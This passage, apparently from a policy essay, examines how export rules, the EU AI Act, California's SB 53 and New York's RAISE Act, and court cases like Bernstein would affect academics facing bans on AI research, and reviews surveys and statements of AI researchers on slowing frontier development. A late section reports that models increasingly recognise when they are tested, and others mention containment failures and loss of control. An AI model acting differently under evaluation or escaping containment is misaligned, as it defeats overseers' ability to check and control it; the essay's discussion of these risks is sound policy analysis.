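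The exclusion covers knowledge but not equipment, so a professor who may freely explain a training method to a colleague in China could still need a licence to send the chips to run it. The exclusion also depends on freedom to publish. A laboratory can lose it by letting a company sponsor veto its papers. It might also lose it by accepting a government grant that requires approval before publication, which Sahoo, Jain and colleagues suggest for work on autonomous systems.

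Officials can also narrow the exclusion without a new statute, because it is part of a regulation. When the Ninth Circuit heard the Bernstein case, the exclusion did not apply to encryption software, even though academics needed it for that subject. Even in its full form, it protects researchers only from export rules, so it would be no defence to a criminal law against developing or possessing a forbidden AI system.

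### Research under European law

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems made solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI before it goes on the market or into service, and companies can use this broader exemption too.

The broader exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A university could test its rescue robots in a simulator or on a heap of rubble in the laboratory without having to comply with the Act. If it sent them to a real earthquake, it could no longer rely on that exemption. The exemption for purely scientific systems might not apply either, because a fire service that uses the robots to find survivors is doing more than research.

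Publishing a model can also be a borderline case. The Act treats a model as on the market if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A university that posts a small research model for other scientists probably doesn't meet this test, but a joint release with a company might.

The exemptions limit only the AI Act, so they would not protect a researcher from a separate ban. A researcher could instead invoke Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which declares that "scientific research shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. A ban could still be lawful if it was set out in legislation, left the core of the freedom intact and went no further than necessary for a legitimate aim. Judges would probably ask whether a milder measure, such as a limit on computing power, would achieve the same aim. The case for the MIRI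 treaty's research restrictions depends on the same question.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights always binds the EU itself, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law. A purely national ban would usually be challenged in national courts, under the national constitution. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of science and research, yet importing or using human embryonic stem cells there without a permit can bring up to three years in prison. Despite the constitutional protection, scientists complained that joining international projects was legally risky. In 2008 the German parliament reduced that uncertainty by clarifying that the penalties applied only to work inside Germany.

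The Charter no longer applies in the United Kingdom, but British researchers can rely on the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. If an Act of Parliament conflicts with that right, a British court can only declare the Act incompatible with the convention, and the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. If Parliament passed a superintelligence ban, a researcher could win such a declaration and still face prosecution.

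European courts can also be slow. In April 2017 Hungary changed its rules for foreign universities in a way that threatened Central European University in Budapest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2020 that the change violated academic freedom, among other rights. By then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

### Universities under the California and New York laws

Neither of the two main state laws on frontier AI bans research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly require developers to publish information and report serious incidents. Both apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster points out that New York exempts academic research and California doesn't.

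SB 53's computing threshold protects nearly every academic. A laboratory with 16 H100 chips would need about 190 years to reach it. Academics who fine-tune a large model that someone else trained should not be covered either, because under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. This addresses a concern about SB 1047, that it might cover academics who build on a company's model.

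A rich university that did train such a model would have less protection. Fines under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The threshold was $100 million before legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The definition of a large developer isn't limited to companies or to income from AI, though legislators presumably had technology companies in mind. Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year, so it could apparently qualify.

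That may become a practical question if universities get much more computing power. SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, ideally within the University of California. It also requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell, before training a model, if the law will cover them. Few AI laws make this certainty an explicit goal.

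The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. The exemption is easy to understand, but it wouldn't clearly cover a commercial service run by Columbia University, an independent research institute, or a Massachusetts university that operated a frontier model in New York.

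### Why a later victory does little for a student

Bernstein won three times in the trial court and once on appeal, but he never got a lasting ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ordered the government in August 1997 to stop enforcing the rules against Snuffle, then suspended her order two weeks later so the government could appeal. After the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling, the government loosened the rules and the case went back to the trial court.

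Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. In October 2002 a government lawyer told the court that officials would not enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to a message on the mailing list Politech. The judge dismissed the case in 2003, finding that Bernstein, by then a professor, no longer had standing to sue. McCullagh (2003) reported that Bernstein had argued with officials for three years before going to court, so the dispute lasted about eleven years.

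The lawsuit probably helped other cryptographers, because it put pressure on the government to relax the rules. But a student choosing a topic has to consider the burden of being the one who sues or is prosecuted.

The earlier model of deterrence shows why good odds in court may not be enough. Suppose again that a topic is worth 10 to a student and a conviction would cost 200. Suppose too that the chance of prosecution is 10%, and that a long case costs the student 100 in lost time, money and job offers, even if the student wins. Without any constitutional protection, a prosecuted student always loses, so the expected loss is

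0.1 × (100 + 200) = 30.

If the Constitution lets the student win nine cases out of ten, it falls to

0.1 × (100 + 0.1 × 200) = 12.

That is a large improvement, but the student should still avoid the topic. Even if the student were certain to win, the expected loss would still be 10, which is the topic's whole value. If a court could settle the matter within weeks, at a cost of 20, and the odds of winning were still nine in ten, the expected loss would be 4 and the student could reasonably go ahead.

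People who face a credible threat of prosecution can challenge a law in court before breaking it. This avoids the risk of prison, but they still have to wait for a ruling. Companies and rich universities can wait that long, but a student with five years of funding usually can't. University lawyers may also tell the student to stop long before a court hears the case.

Legislators could make winning in court more useful by requiring courts to decide these cases quickly. They could also copy SB 53's rule for whistleblowers, under which a judge's order temporarily protecting an employee from retaliation stays in force while the company appeals. Under the same rule, Bernstein could have published Snuffle online in 1997 while the government appealed.

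## What AI researchers say about limits on AI research

Many AI researchers now think frontier AI is developing too fast, and some want governments to be able to slow it down. But wanting to slow development is different from wanting to ban a research method, and hardly anyone has asked researchers about such a ban.

### Whether most researchers want to slow down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

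The majority in favor of "slowing or stopping" includes both people who want each new model to wait three months for safety tests and people who would shut the companies down. People can hold either view without thinking that publishing a training algorithm should be a crime.

Whether a voluntary survey finds a majority also depends on who chooses to answer. Suppose 40% of AI researchers want to slow down, and they are twice as likely as the others to return the questionnaire. Then 80 of every 140 answers, or 57%, will favour slowing down. A survey could also understate support for slowing down, for instance if worried company staff are afraid to answer.

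In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a journal to take a survey, and 2,778 of them (14%) did. Half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the results overstated how worried the field was.

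The 2023 respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A 2026 majority for slowing down may therefore reflect a real change of opinion, or it could mean that different people answered.

### What worried researchers in 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a larger survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They ran it at University College London from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

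Of these researchers, 9% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87% said the benefits were at least as great as the risks. These answers are weak evidence of their views on limits, because most people would say the same of cars and still want speed limits.

Of the 3,718 researchers who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 4% named regulation and 1% feared that progress would slow or stop. The 4% includes people who worried about too little regulation, so at most one researcher in 20 was mainly afraid of limits on AI, even though California's legislature was considering SB 1047 at the time.

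That is weak evidence against a chilling effect. Respondents were asked for only one worry, and a researcher could be quite afraid of a ban and still worry more about fraud. The survey also closed before Fei-Fei Li publicly attacked SB 1047, and more than a year before anyone introduced a superintelligence bill.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that nearly a quarter of the answers concerned the way people use AI, such as malicious use, careless use or overuse. Only 3% of respondents were most worried about existential risk, a figure that was about the same in universities and companies. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, points out that the focus on use fits calls to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. But a worry about use doesn't show which policy a researcher supports. A researcher who fears that criminals will misuse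 a model might want to stop its developer from publishing it.

The respondents accepted some limits on how developers build AI. Only about one in four thought AI companies should be free to train on any public text or images, and more than 65% wanted them to get permission or at least offer an opt-out. About 47% of academics and 43% of researchers in industry would require the creator's explicit permission. If that rule applied to universities too, it would stop much research on language models. But the question was only about companies, so academics may not have been thinking of their own work.

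Two-thirds of respondents to the UCL team's survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. This supports making developers pay for harm, as SB 1047 would have done in some cases, more clearly than it supports a ban. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, which would be hard to combine with controls on who can train or possess them. The UCL team did not define "open source", so respondents may have meant different things by it.

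About half the researchers in the sample thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was inevitable. They were more likely than the others to want AI "developed as quickly as possible", but also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry, though only 5% did so, compared with 1% of the others.

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three other surveys. In one, which had a response rate of 8%, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. In another, by the Pew Research Center, 1,013 AI experts shared the public's wish for more regulation. In the third, 77% of 475 AAAI members prioritised giving AI systems an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly. The word "acceptable" probably raised that figure, since few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance of risks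 and benefits. None of the three results separates support for safety tests from support for research bans.

### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the study that comes closest to asking about a ban on a research direction. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, 14% of the 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

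Twenty of the 25 researchers identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner, and that laws and institutions would not keep up.

Employees of the leading companies took rapid AI self-improvement more seriously than academics did. They said they had seen sceptical predictions fail in their own laboratories and that managers encouraged them to discuss the danger. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, such as a shortage of good research ideas. Sceptics added that AI companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will soon do. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

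The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. The interviewers looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and found ten more through personal contacts and recommendations. The team also had its own views. Krueger told Fortune that it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that was not clearly aligned. An interviewer later wrote in The Attack Surface, a newsletter, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same, is "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

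The interviewers also asked about "red lines" that developers should not cross "or that should trigger a big response", and opinion was divided. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. Drafters of the British bill faced the same difficulty when they made numerical thresholds count only as evidence. A researcher at a leading company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another company researcher feared that developers might cross a fixed line, find that it was "not that big of a deal", and lose useful progress to a pointless ban.

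A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly summarizes the case for a simple rule. Such a rule will sometimes stop harmless work, but an official can't easily bend it, and a scientist can tell what it prohibits.

Some participants also heard an outline of a treaty that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Such a treaty would be very close to a ban on a method, but the question was optional, and a sample of 25 selected people cannot show what researchers in general think of the idea.

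Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. In the detailed results, five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. A reporting duty would not stop any project, so it should deter much less lawful research than a criminal ban would. Half of the 20 people with a clear opinion expected companies to keep their research-capable models to themselves, a worry that a reporting duty would also address.

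The interviews also contain hints of a chill that legislation didn't cause. One company researcher said that academics feel they can't talk about an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of AI improving AI) or they will "lose funding or something". A doctoral student said that raising the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If they are right, some academics already avoid studying self-improving AI because of what colleagues might think, much as Penney's theory of conformity predicts. The number of academic papers on the subject would then be low even before a ban, so economists who used it as a baseline could underestimate how many people a ban might deter.

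### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

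The signatories asked for tools that could slow AI down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Some clearly want more than the group requested. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

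The statement also doesn't specify which tools to use. They could be meters that record how much computation a data centre uses, which would hardly affect a university, or they could include some of the measures on Scher's list, such as official review of papers. An employee could sign because they want the meters and still strongly oppose the review.

An impressive number of people signed, but the signatures don't measure opinion across the field as a poll would. If Scher and colleagues were right that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, the signatories equal less than a quarter of that number, and some of them are managers. Many of the staff who didn't sign may never have considered it. Signing was probably easier for people whose own chief executive had signed. Many signatories were still cautious, and 267 of the 1,134 had withheld their names as of 28 July, according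 to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day.

A simple game illustrates why people might ask for help slowing down while still working at full speed. The hypothetical numbers below are each outcome's value to a company.

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 2 |
| Company goes ahead | 12 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains more by going ahead. The same is true for the rival, so both go ahead and get 5 when they could have had 10. If inspectors can reliably catch a company that goes ahead, and the penalty is 4, going ahead is worth 8 if the rival waits and 1 if it doesn't. Waiting is then better in both cases. The signatories are in effect asking governments to make such a penalty possible.

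The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. The computer scientist Conitzer (November 2026) also used game theory to study this choice in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, but argued that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out. If a company that went ahead alone would probably lose control of its AI, the 12 in the table might be a 0. The company should then wait as long as its rival does, even without a treaty.

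### The statements of autumn 2026

Later statements went further than *Pacing the Frontier* in some ways, but none of the requests below would outlaw a research method. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that more than 100 AI experts signed a letter in September asking for more independent oversight of the most advanced AI companies. Such oversight would not necessarily affect academics.

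On 28 September more than 20 researchers published a paper on the danger of an intelligence explosion. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. The researchers cited Anthropic's figures showing that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only light supervision in August, up from 1% in March. They feared that years of progress could happen within months and that people could lose control, but they also expected medical cures to arrive years earlier.

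The paper urged governments to prepare, which is compatible with doing the research. Pachocki had said in 2025 that building automated researchers was one of OpenAI's main priorities. A person can think research is dangerous and still pursue it, perhaps because they expect that a less careful rival will do it otherwise. That position is open to criticism, but holding it doesn't mean supporting a ban.

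In October, about 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to enforce AI safety standards (Reuters, 2026, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*). They also wanted companies to block internet access by default for models that can hack (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*), and they wanted AI breaches made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

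The scientists' approach, like the one biologists chose at Asilomar, adds precautions but lets the research continue. A computer scientist could still study how AI breaks into computers, but only on an isolated network. This would cost a large company very little. A small university group might not have the staff to maintain such a network, and could give up the work even though it remained legal.

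*Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (Amprazis, 2026), a Greek article, describes a proposal by 400 scientists for an oversight body, stricter security, independent checks and a record of serious incidents. Its headline says they were asking for an international "brake", so people who read only the headline could easily have thought they wanted something stronger. A student who took the word literally might avoid work that none of the 400 had asked anyone to stop.

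The most hostile statement about a particular research direction is the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), released on 18 November, which targets Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI. It will have achieved its purpose if it makes Anthropic more careful. But like the KAIST boycott, it might also discourage people it was not aimed at, such as a university group that studies self-improvement on small models.

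### Researchers who object

Researchers do not seem to have organised a counter-statement in 2026, so the objections come mainly from individuals. In the interviews, opponents of red lines mostly argued that nobody could define or enforce a good one. Only some made the broader argument that red lines would stop beneficial research. Better drafting and inspections might win over people whose objection is practical, but not people who think a fixed limit would prevent too much progress.

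*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by another researcher, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, welcomes outside oversight and international coordination but argues that slowing down does too little. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so the statement argues that tests reveal less and less about how models would behave if nobody could control them. If so, extra time would be less valuable than supporters of pacing hope, because researchers might spend it running tests that a dangerous model could pass.

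This objection could lead to different policies. If more time can't make the technology safe, a government might permanently ban further development. It could instead fund research on evaluation methods that a model cannot detect, but a strict ban might prevent that research.

### Who would pay for a limit

Answers about limits are easier to interpret with the cost to each group in mind. The table gives the probable effects of four limits.

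| Limit | Staff at leading AI companies | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development at every leading company | Less work on the largest models, but little risk of falling behind | Later access to better models |
| Ban on automated AI research | Loss of an important way to speed up their work | Loss of projects in which AI designs or trains other AI |
| Ban on publishing training methods | Small, since companies already keep many methods secret | Severe, since their careers depend on publishing |
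| Isolation of models that can hack | Some expense | Possibly too expensive for small groups |

An academic who supports slowing frontier AI development is mostly asking other people to make the sacrifice. The academic may be right, but this opinion is a poor guide to how they would regard a ban on their own methods. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* deserve more credit by this standard, because any slowdown would affect their own work.

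Researchers at the leading AI companies might benefit from a slowdown. If every company slows down equally, the current leaders will keep their lead, and newcomers will find it harder to catch up. Senior staff often own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest in a rule that protects those leaders. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke.

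A ban on automated AI research would also protect the jobs of the people it restricts. In six of the 25 interviews, researchers worried that AI would make human workers irrelevant or unemployed. A professor said that once AI improves itself, companies "don't need so many researchers". Some researchers may therefore favour such a ban partly out of self-interest, just as others oppose it because their current project depends on automation.

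Researchers' views differed less by employer in the UCL survey than in the interviews. Researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI, and 7% of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of other researchers. But the survey counted any company as a firm, while the interviews singled out the five that build the most capable models. The two studies also took place a year apart, and AI could do much less research then than it can now.

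Comparing fields is even harder, because O'Donovan and colleagues tested for differences by employer, sex and several beliefs, but not by field. They found their sample through papers listed under AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing, so they would not have invited a roboticist who had listed papers only under robotics. The survey therefore can't show what multi-robot researchers think, although the draft bans might cover some of their methods.

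### The question nobody has asked

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they have dropped, renamed or decided not to start a project because they expected a law to restrict it. Nor does anyone seem to have asked them how likely they think a ban on their own subject is. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers limits on products. Its median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. A doctoral student needs a similar estimate for research, since delaying the release of a company's model would not normally prevent anyone from finishing a thesis.

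Finke proposes a survey of AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the remedies they prefer. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries. The survey would help treaty negotiators, but to detect a chilling effect it would also need questions about which of their own projects the experts had abandoned, and whether the law they expected would have covered those projects.

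A survey could also measure how much support for slowing down depends on the wording. A random half of the respondents would say whether they favoured "slowing frontier AI development", and the other half whether they favoured making it a crime to do research on better training methods. With about 400 answers in each group, the survey could reliably detect a difference between 55% support in one group and 45% in the other. If 4% of the people invited gave usable answers, as at UCL, this would take about 20,000 invitations, a fifth of the number the UCL team sent.

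The best time to ask AI researchers about limits on their work is before any ban takes effect. Under a criminal ban, prosecutors could use a researcher's admission of renaming a project as evidence. Some of the health researchers whom Kempner approached feared a subpoena even though they had broken no law.
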